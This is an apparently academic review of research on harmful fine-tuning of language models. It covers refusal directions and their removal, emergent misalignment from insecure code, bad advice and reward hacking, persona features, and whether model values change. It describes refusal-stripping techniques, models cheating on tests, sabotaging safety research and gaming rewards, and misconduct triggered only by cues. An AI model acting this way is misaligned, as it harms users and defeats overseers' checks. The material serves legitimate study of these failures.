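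Safety training also doesn't have to be so shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with one that presents the training material in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed harmful text between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one.

The shallow account complicates the comparison with vice for the model before fine-tuning as well as after it. If safety training changed almost nothing past the opening of a response, the base model's behavior was mostly intact, and the safety-trained model may have had little that functioned as a value against harm for fine-tuning to destroy.

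### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They selected the one direction in each model's internal activity that best controlled refusal. Suppressing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

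This offers another explanation of why so little training is enough. The activity at any point in such a model can vary along thousands of independent directions. If refusal depends mostly on one of them, a small change to the weights could disable refusal and leave the rest of the model almost untouched. But Arditi and colleagues suppressed the direction themselves, so their experiments show that a small change would be enough without establishing that fine-tuning makes that change. They are also unsure what the direction represents. It might represent harm or danger, in which case suppressing it could affect whether the model recognizes harm as well as whether it refuses.

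The two accounts are compatible and may describe the same mechanism. Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction in the fixed text between the user's request and the model's answer, just before the model writes its first token. A strong signal there could make "I cannot" the likely opening.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that refusal involves more than one direction. All the models it tested had cone-shaped regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, so the direction that Arditi and colleagues picked out in each model is probably one of many that would have worked.

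In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal to see whether models refuse different things in different ways. These included refusals to help with crimes, to answer incomplete questions and to do things beyond the model's abilities. They measured how similar the directions for these refusals were on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of the directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal.

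Suppressing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. To reduce every kind of refusal, the researchers had to build a direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds. Arditi and colleagues' claim is therefore fairly accurate about how to control safety refusals, but it is a poor description of everything that makes a model decline.

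### What else changes when refusals go

Removing refusals can damage other abilities, and how much depends heavily on the method. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) removed refusals from six open models in two ways, by fine-tuning them and by editing their weights to remove the refusal direction. Three were ordinary chat models, and three were related reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table shows average changes from the original models, as relative changes for refusals and general performance and in percentage points for factual errors.

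| Measure | Fine-tuning | Removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests, chat models | −62.3% | −74.4% |
| Refusals of harmful requests, reasoning models | −45.3% | −29.3% |
| General performance, chat models | −16.1% | −0.3% |
| General performance, reasoning models | −10.7% | −4.0% |
| Wrong answers on a truthfulness test, all models | +8.9 points | +3.6 points |
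| Summaries with factual errors, all models | +41.2 points | −1.7 points |

On average across all six models, fine-tuning reduced general performance by 13.4% and removing the direction reduced it by 2.2%. The loss from fine-tuning varied considerably between abilities. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the chat models, fell from 68.3 to 58.1 on a broad test of knowledge, but from 79.9 to 30.9 on a test of following instructions. After fine-tuning, 96.7% of its summaries contained factual errors, up from 54.7%.

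Most of this damage probably comes from the particular training that Halloran used, not from the loss of refusals. When he removed the direction from Llama-3.1-8B instead of fine-tuning it, the model lost more of its refusals, but its scores on the same two tests hardly changed. Those tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so they cannot establish whether the edit also changed what the model favours.

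Reasoning models refused less than chat models to begin with, and both methods removed a smaller share of their refusals. A version of Qwen3-4B still refused 70.6% of harmful requests after Halloran removed its refusal direction, down from 81.2%. Removing the direction also reduced general performance more in the reasoning models than in the chat models. Arditi and colleagues had studied only chat models, and their single direction seems to explain less about how reasoning models refuse.

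The effect on truthfulness is harder to interpret. Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models on knowledge, science and mathematics, and the largest model in each family scored within about 1.5 points of the original. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where those models lost 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which safety training also covers. The edit may have weakened the models' inhibition against repeating popular falsehoods without reducing their knowledge.

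## How narrow training produces broad misconduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The requests were harmless, so the examples didn't teach the model to answer questions it would normally decline. But the model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misconduct that appears after fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow field.

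### The security-course control

Betley and colleagues asked the model open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fitted human values and on coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 on values and at least 50 on coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the samples were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48 fixed in advance.

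In a second set of examples, the code was nearly the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a security course. Fine-tuning on this set produced little of the broad misconduct.

The answers in the two sets were almost identical, so if the model had learned only to write insecure code, both sets should have had similar effects on its other behaviour. The sets differed in what the code implied about its author. Someone who puts a security hole in a stranger's program without mentioning it is either malicious or indifferent to the consequences, while someone who writes the same code for a class that asked for it is being helpful. The control therefore suggests that the model learns a motive as well as a behaviour, and a motive affects what it does in far more situations than a programming habit does.

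Later work has complicated this result. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, misbehaved after training on the security-course examples if the test questions contained cues from them, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The harmless reason had apparently confined the misconduct to certain contexts rather than preventing it. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a much smaller model and found no advantage for the security-course version. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose.

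### Other kinds of bad example

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment without insecure code, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Earlier work cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that these examples produced misalignment more effectively than insecure code and left the models more coherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% when they were trained on good advice in the same fields.

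The bad examples can also come from the model's own attempts at a task. In reinforcement learning, a model rewarded for passing a test may learn to pass by cheating, which is called reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming tasks that allowed such cheating, and the models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that correct code would fail but cheating would succeed. Misalignment rose at about the point in training when the model began to cheat, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to. In other runs, the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that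 hadn't. This is much like the security-course control, because the conduct was the same and only its meaning changed. (Training the model beforehand on documents that presented cheating as acceptable gave no such protection.)

Researchers disagree about how reliable emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and reports that stopping training early usually avoids it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code made all four models tested less aligned, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models. But Vetter and colleagues used models with only 7 to 27 billion weights, so the effect can't require a very large model for every kind of training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports inducing the effect, but describes it as considerably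 more brittle than earlier work implied and suggests that quirks of the datasets and tests may account for part of it.

### A persona that exists before the training

One of Nadaf's two explanations of why narrow training affects behaviour broadly is the accumulation account. On this account, the weight changes that optimize the model for the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour, and these side effects add up.

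On the inference account, the examples are evidence about who is writing. A model's pre-training text comes from many authors, whose traits carry over between subjects. A person who is reckless about money, for example, tends to be reckless about medicine too. Internal patterns that track the kind of author help the model predict this text. The model can also use these patterns to portray a persona, a character with a consistent manner and conduct. Training on bad advice makes a reckless author more likely, and because the model uses the same patterns for every subject, its answers change on all of them.

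If the inference account is right, the relevant pattern should already exist before the bad training. Removing it should prevent emergent misalignment, and adding it to an untouched model should produce the same misconduct without any training. Nadaf tested these three predictions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights.

To find the pattern, Nadaf first had the model process the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activity on its words had to come from the description. Nadaf did this in four unrelated fields, and for each one took the four directions that best captured the difference. Such a set of directions is called a subspace.

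The subspaces from the four fields overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. The model apparently represents recklessness in much the same way whether the subject is code or sport. Writing style doesn't explain the overlap, because about 82% of the shared part lay outside the directions for style.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model to give bad advice while keeping the persona subspace out of its internal activity. Let *h* be the list of numbers that makes up the activity at some point in the model, and let *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The procedure replaces *h* with

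*h*′ = *h* − Σ (*v*ᵢ · *h*) *v*ᵢ

Each product *v*ᵢ · *h* measures how far the activity points along one persona direction, and the formula subtracts that amount. With ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. The figure was 0.0% when the subspace was held out throughout training, and 27.5% when a random subspace of the same size was held out instead.

In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the persona pattern to the activity of the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers rose with the strength of the added pattern, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. At the highest of these strengths, the original model behaved worse than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

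A third experiment applied the same formula to the gradient instead of the activity, so that training could not change the weights along the persona directions. The share of misaligned answers was 26.6%, almost the same as the 26.7% in ordinary training. Nadaf concludes that fine-tuning brings out the persona by changing the weights in other directions, which is possible because the activity in one layer depends on all the earlier layers. The result suggests that a developer can't prevent the misalignment just by protecting the weights that seem most closely connected with the persona.

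These experiments support the inference account, but they have a serious gap. Holding out the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its score for giving bad advice in the training field fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf can't tell whether the procedure removed a disposition to misbehave or the ability to portray any bad character. It may be impossible to separate the two here, since giving reckless advice in one field is plausibly part of the same disposition. Removing the subspace from a model after its bad training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so the persona pattern seems more important for forming the disposition than for expressing it. All the measurements come from one model.

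### Where the persona comes from

Vetter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method and in four models. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many thousands of features, some of which respond to a recognizable theme. They compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, to filter out changes that any medical or legal training would cause. Training on bad advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and unrestricted characters, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

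Most of these changes could have been harmless side effects, so the researchers steered about 30 promising features in each model. Roughly one in five could produce misconduct in a well-behaved model. The most powerful, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, responded to attempts to turn an assistant "evil". Strengthening it made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning that model had reached only 35%. Steering features picked at random from those that training had changed had almost no effect. Steering could also reduce misconduct in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, where strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

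To find out what text might have formed these features, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. They found fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. They then fine-tuned three of the models on selections of these documents. This did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, which suggests that harmful content alone is not enough. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on new questions and answers that another model wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with far less incoherence.

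Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pre-training to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one. A fan page describes a villain, whereas an assistant's harmful answer presents the harm as the assistant's own conduct. But the experiment could not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the phrasing of machine-written text. Whether a model that takes on a persona also has its values is a further question.

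Another study suggests that the format matters. For *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected human-written answers to chemistry questions from the website Stack Exchange. Training on the lowest-rated answers produced broad misalignment, so machine phrasing can't be essential. However, training on the highest-rated answers also produced some, and it's hard to see how good chemistry answers would suggest a bad author. This part of the effect may be more like the way harmless fine-tuning data weakens refusals.

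### An objection to the persona explanation

Li and colleagues think talk of evil personas is misleading. They measured how close 822 prompts were, in the original model's internal activity, to the average of the prompts used for the harmful fine-tuning. Closer prompts tended to get worse answers after that training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and misconduct was −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with better behaviour. When the researchers instead prompted a model to act evil, they found no consistent pattern of this kind.

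Format also had a large effect. Presenting the same bad content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Models trained on medical and financial advice changed in similar directions, but the direction from insecure code was unrelated to the medical one. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found with insecure code raised misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

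This evidence counts against the simplest version of the persona explanation, in which training makes a single evil character take over everywhere. It counts less against a version in which training ties a persona more firmly to some contexts than to others. Nadaf did find that three separately trained models had shifted in nearly the same direction, but Li and colleagues would also expect this, because all three had learned from bad advice. Nobody has yet shown that one persona pattern explains both the effects of training on bad advice and those of training on insecure code.

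### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could fit its training examples by giving bad advice either only about medicine or about everything, because the loss doesn't measure its answers on other subjects. The loss alone therefore can't explain why training so often produces the broader behavior.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions and found, according to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), that the broad one fits the training examples with a lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on how the model predicts text like that in its pre-training data. A plausible reason is that the narrow solution has to include a boundary. To give bad advice in general, the model can rely on a distinction it already draws between reckless and careful authors. To give bad advice only about medicine, it must also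 learn to behave differently on other topics, and nothing in the examples teaches that.

Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They were looking for a narrower solution, a model that fit the examples as well as the others but behaved better elsewhere. With larger sets of test questions, the best improvement in behavior elsewhere was only about 2 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. A model's general misconduct depended largely on how well it had learned the bad advice.

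Gradients, which show how training on one example affects other answers, also link insecure code to broader misconduct. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The insecure example was closer to the harmful answers than the secure one in 86.5% of random pairs in a Mistral model and 60.4% in a Qwen model, compared with 50% expected by chance. But both models were already misaligned, so this doesn't establish that the link existed before training.

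Nadaf measured the effect of motive before training. In 69% of the groups of test prompts, the first step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than the first step on the security-course version did. The difference was small, about 7% of what the two steps had in common. A first step on harmless chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did. Motive therefore makes some difference from the start, but much of the early movement has another cause, which Nadaf did not identify.

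When the training data does penalize the broad solution, models can learn a boundary, though not necessarily the one a developer would want. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that involved fish contained poisonous ingredients, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It had learned to limit its misconduct to conversations about fish and the sea, but its misconduct there still went well beyond poisonous recipes.

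### Broad misconduct without lost refusals

A model that has lost its refusals through fine-tuning helps with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) treats these as related but distinct failures and introduces a benchmark, EMERGE, that measures them separately.

The benchmark covers eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items. They left out items from the same field as a model's training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice could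 give more of it without having changed more broadly.

For each behaviour, let *r* be the rate before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate after it. The benchmark reports the shift

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

which is the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. If a model deceived in 60% of its answers before training and 80% after it, Δ would be 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

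| Model | Overall shift | Deception | Dangerous content | Weapons | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.176 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.080 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | 0.036 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | 0.035 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.024 | +3.8 |
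| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | 0.053 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.000 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

After training, the two Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often but behaved considerably worse, especially by deceiving. Even in Ministral, the most affected model, refusals fell by only 6.3 percentage points, far less than in GPT-3.5 Turbo after direct training on harmful requests. These figures are averages over many kinds of prompt, so refusals may have fallen more on the most dangerous ones. The benchmark also didn't include the opposite case, a model that has lost its refusals but otherwise behaves well.

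Susceptibility was not clearly related to model size. Deception rose in every model, but it was already common before training, at 46% to 70%. This high starting rate leaves less room for a rise and makes the shifts look large. Matched training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, because its scores on general tests fell by 6.7 points. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method left part of the network untouched. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

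Domingues and colleagues also put Betley's eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned models. The rate from those questions tracked the overall shift well, but was a much weaker guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on Betley's questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Vetter and colleagues had seen similar variety inside one model, where one feature led to declarations of world domination and another to lectures on how women and men should behave. Fine-tuning on bad examples seems able to bring out different bad characters, depending on the model and the examples.

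## Whether the model's values have changed

A language model that suddenly starts behaving badly after harmful fine-tuning may have changed its values, but its behavior can also have other causes. The same is true of people. A pharmacist who starts selling lethal doses may have stopped caring whether strangers die, but it may also be that a supervisor who used to block such sales has left, or that the pharmacist has had a brain injury.

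### Three premises

The argument that the model's values have changed runs as follows:

1. A model's functional values are the stable dispositions that settle what it favours across ordinary prompts.
2. Harmful fine-tuning changes those dispositions.
3. The changed conduct appears on plain requests, with no pressure and no disguise.

If all three premises are true, fine-tuning has changed the model's values. Nothing in the prompt is overriding good values or misleading the model about the request.

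The first premise is mostly a definition, but it makes claims about values testable, because a disposition that settles what a model favours should also affect its answers to questions outside its training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had given different majority answers. They trained three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, then asked the models questions that the training had not covered. The more the training favoured one group, the more the models' answers to the new questions matched that group's. The shift was smaller than on the questions covered in training, and it levelled off once one group supplied about 70% of the training answers.

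Some of these preferences were also stable. Liu and colleagues tried to change Llama-3.1-8B's answers using three methods that don't alter its weights. When two rounds of training had both favoured Republican answers, 0% to 6% of the model's answers changed. When both rounds had left the model neutral, 21% to 58% changed.

Training can shift a model's values even if nobody means it to. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets the values a model expresses, even when the data is meant only to teach it to follow instructions. Later training on people's preferences had little effect on those values.

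Surveys are a weak test of values, in models as in people. Open-ended conduct is a better test, and it provides the main support for the second and third premises. The models that Betley's team fine-tuned misbehaved in response to innocent questions, and those that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned answered undisguised harmful requests.

### Misconduct that needs a cue

Not every fine-tuned model misbehaves on ordinary prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. When a system prompt told the models to format their answers as Python code, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. A similar cue still worked on models that had received 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure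 code.

A formatting instruction puts no pressure on the model and disguises nothing, so these results are consistent with the third premise. They limit the first premise, because the bad disposition no longer operates across ordinary prompts. A person who is cruel only to waiters still has a fault of character, though a narrower one, and the same seems true of these models.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) challenge the third premise more directly in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two open models on ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, with answers that another model had written in an evil, flattering or fabricating character. They then made 100 harmful requests, framed to suit the character. The two models with the evil character gave usable harmful help 76% and 81% of the time.

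The researchers also measured a direction for evil in the models' internal activity. It was strongly active when one of these specially framed requests succeeded and stayed near its normal level when a plain harmful request failed. So the evil-trained model still refused at least some plain requests, and it took a special prompt to overcome its refusal, much as with a jailbroken model. If misconduct from fine-tuning and misconduct from jailbreaks depend on the same internal pattern, it becomes harder to distinguish changing a model's values from manipulating its input.

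However, the same specially framed requests succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time on the original models, so the training made the difference, even if the prompt was also necessary. Because the prompts failed on the originals, Su and colleagues could observe the shared pattern only in models they had already fine-tuned. Their results don't establish that an ordinary jailbreak of an untouched model works the same way. They also acknowledge that their evidence about internal patterns is correlational.

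The evil-trained models also gave malicious answers to harmless questions without any special framing, as the third premise requires. But the study shows that a model can acquire a bad character and still keep many of its refusals. For an emergently misaligned model, the third premise is therefore easier to defend as a claim about harmless questions than about harmful requests.

### Whether only a guard has gone

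One rival explanation is that safety training gave the model a guard that blocked harmful answers but did not give it good values. On this view, harmful fine-tuning removed the guard and changed nothing else.

A toy formula makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a model gives each possible answer *a* the score

V(*a*) = H(*a*) − *w* D(*a*)

and chooses the answer with the highest score. H(*a*) is how helpful the answer is, D(*a*) is how much harm it would do, and *w* is the weight the model gives to avoiding harm. (Real models need not compute anything like this.) On the value-change view, safety training made *w* positive and harmful fine-tuning reduced it to zero or below. On the guard reading, *w* was zero all along, and a separate rule rejected any answer whose D was too high.

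Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, provides the best evidence that refusal is separate from the model's moral judgement. The paper studies OLMo-3, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier in its training. The model's internal patterns for moral content formed during pre-training. They rotated once in later training, by about 40 degrees, and then stayed stable. The refusal direction was largely new in later training. Removing it cut refusals on a set of test requests from 25% to zero, but the model's score for moral judgement fell only from 0.75 to 0.73.

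Another experiment swapped parts of the model's internal activity between matched requests to find out what refusal depended on. It depended on a single pattern for harm and on little of the wider moral content the model used to judge right and wrong. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside that moral content. This detailed causal work covers only one model, which has 7 billion weights, and a similar check on a Llama model suggested that its refusals do draw on broader moral content.

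If the guard reading is right, removing refusals should not affect tasks in which the model never refuses. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested this with up-or-down bets, on which the original models made 10,800 decisions without refusing once. With the refusal direction removed from its weights, a Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and a Qwen model did so 7.4 points more often. Removing refusals therefore changed other choices too. But optimism about a bet isn't a moral value, so the result is stronger evidence against a clean removal than for a change in *w*.

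Emergent misalignment is a bigger problem for the guard reading. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, with no training in refusing harmful ones. It scored 7% on the paper's measure of misalignment because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general misconduct. When the researchers fine-tuned it on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the normal version did. Removing a guard can't explain this, because the model never had one.

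In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) defends a related idea that avoids part of this problem. On this view, training on insecure code erodes everything the model learned about being a good assistant, so the base model's habits return. In the Qwen models Giordani studied, the base model and the misaligned model both gave a fairly high probability to a harmful example answer about killing people, while the safety-trained model gave it a low one. The GPT-4o version without refusals had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and training on insecure code could erode that learning too.

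Erosion would explain where the bad conduct comes from, but the model's values could still have changed. A reformed gambler who relapses has returned to old values, which differ from the ones the gambler held last year. Giordani also found that training on insecure code and training on the same code written for a security course pushed the model's weights in different and sometimes opposite directions. What erodes therefore depends on what the examples imply about the assistant, which we would also expect if the model's values had changed.

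The guard reading also includes the claim that refusals never had good values behind them. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of generalization in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They began with a small model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers about a single kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had revised the safe answers to follow one of four ethical codes, based on consequences, duties, virtues or serving human authority.

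Harmful answers fell by at least 56 percentage points across a range of harms, most of which the training didn't cover. A guard could also generalize this way. But the models also changed their answers to 360 questions about ethical beliefs, which had nothing to do with refusing. Training based on consequences made a model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, and training based on duty did the reverse. Two other codes provide weaker evidence, because the code of serving authority carried over less clearly and the original model already agreed with virtue ethics.

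Del Pinal and colleagues trained on answers that gave ethical reasons. But if a model has mainly learned to open with "I cannot", like the version of Llama-2 described earlier, its refusals may have little basis in its values. The guard reading is therefore more plausible for some safety training than for others, and much more plausible for refusal-stripped models than for emergently misaligned ones.

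### Obedience without ill will

Perhaps the model now does what anyone asks, with no preference for harm. It would then treat a request for a poison the same way as a request for a recipe. On this reading, the model is amoral, and any ill will comes from the user.

In the toy formula, obedience means that *w* is zero. Suppose a user asks how to make money quickly. Selling old furniture scores 5 for helpfulness and 0 for harm, while running a scam scores 4 and 6. With *w* at zero, the totals are 5 for the furniture and 4 for the scam, so the model suggests selling furniture. If *w* is −0.5, harm raises an answer's score, so the scam's total becomes 4 + 3 = 7 and the model suggests the scam instead. An obedient model would help with a scam if the user asked for one, but wouldn't suggest it unprompted.

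The GPT-4o version without refusals fits this description quite well, and so would an ideal refusal-stripped model, but an emergently misaligned model doesn't. For example, after Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money.

A defender of the obedience reading could reply that fine-tuning changed the model's idea of what users want. Every innocent question in the training data came with a bad answer, so an obedient model might conclude that people prefer bad answers. The written reasoning of some models counts against this. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona or called itself AntiGPT. This suggests that, at least in those cases,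 training changed the character giving the answers rather than the model's view of users.

For refusal-stripped models, the obedience and value-change readings are closer than they seem. A model that gave harm some weight before fine-tuning and gives it none afterwards has changed its functional values, and someone who gives no weight to another person's death is vicious in the sense used here. The two readings differ only if the model gave harm no weight before fine-tuning either, in which case the dispute is about the guard.

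The formula is too simple for emergently misaligned models. Domingues and colleagues found that models which misbehave equally often can differ widely in the kinds of misconduct they show, whereas a single *w* would suggest that they misbehave in much the same ways. Harmful fine-tuning seems to change a model's preferences more in some areas of conduct than in others.

### A different character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a language model to an author who can portray many characters. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character that answers users. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and values, as people do with characters in a novel, but are more wary of attributing them to the model itself.

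This suggests another explanation besides a change in values. Harmful fine-tuning may have changed the character being played but not the values of whatever plays it, just as an actor who plays Macbeth after years of playing Hamlet does not become a murderer.

Whether the model's values have changed depends on what there is to the model besides the Assistant character. On one view that Marks and colleagues describe, the model is a neutral simulator, like a computer's operating system, and all goals belong to the characters. The simulator then has no values of its own that could stay the same when the Assistant changes. On the opposite view, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask.

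On an intermediate view, the model has a simple mechanism for choosing which character to portray. If a developer trained the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the mechanism might switch from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. Neither character would be lying, but the system as a whole would deceive the user. A model's values could therefore differ from those of every character it portrays.

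Critics who expect advanced AI to be dangerous put most weight on this possibility. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a little tuning can make a model profess virtue or vice. It argues that the important question is what drives the machinery that chooses which persona the model presents.

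The role reading predicts that the model's older preferences survive outside the role it is playing. Marks and colleagues describe a test that comes close to checking this, although they ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not undergone harmful fine-tuning. They wrote a user message that promised the model a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, then cut the message off just before the result and let the model finish it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, it tended to pick the side that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

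Later training had therefore affected what the model favoured even when it was writing the user's words. This is some evidence against a sharp division between the Assistant and the rest of the model, but Marks and colleagues do not think it settles the question, since the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. Running the same test on a model before and after harmful fine-tuning would be more informative.

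The persona explanation also fits poorly with models whose self-descriptions don't match their behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad example. They then showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the badly behaved one at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the well-behaved one every time, although they also gave many harmful answers.

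The researchers next showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own very harmful answers only 14% of the time, but its own harmless answers 97% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues call models like the financial one coherent and models like the insecure-code one inverted. Either kind of self-description might be part of the performance, so neither is reliable evidence of the model's underlying values.

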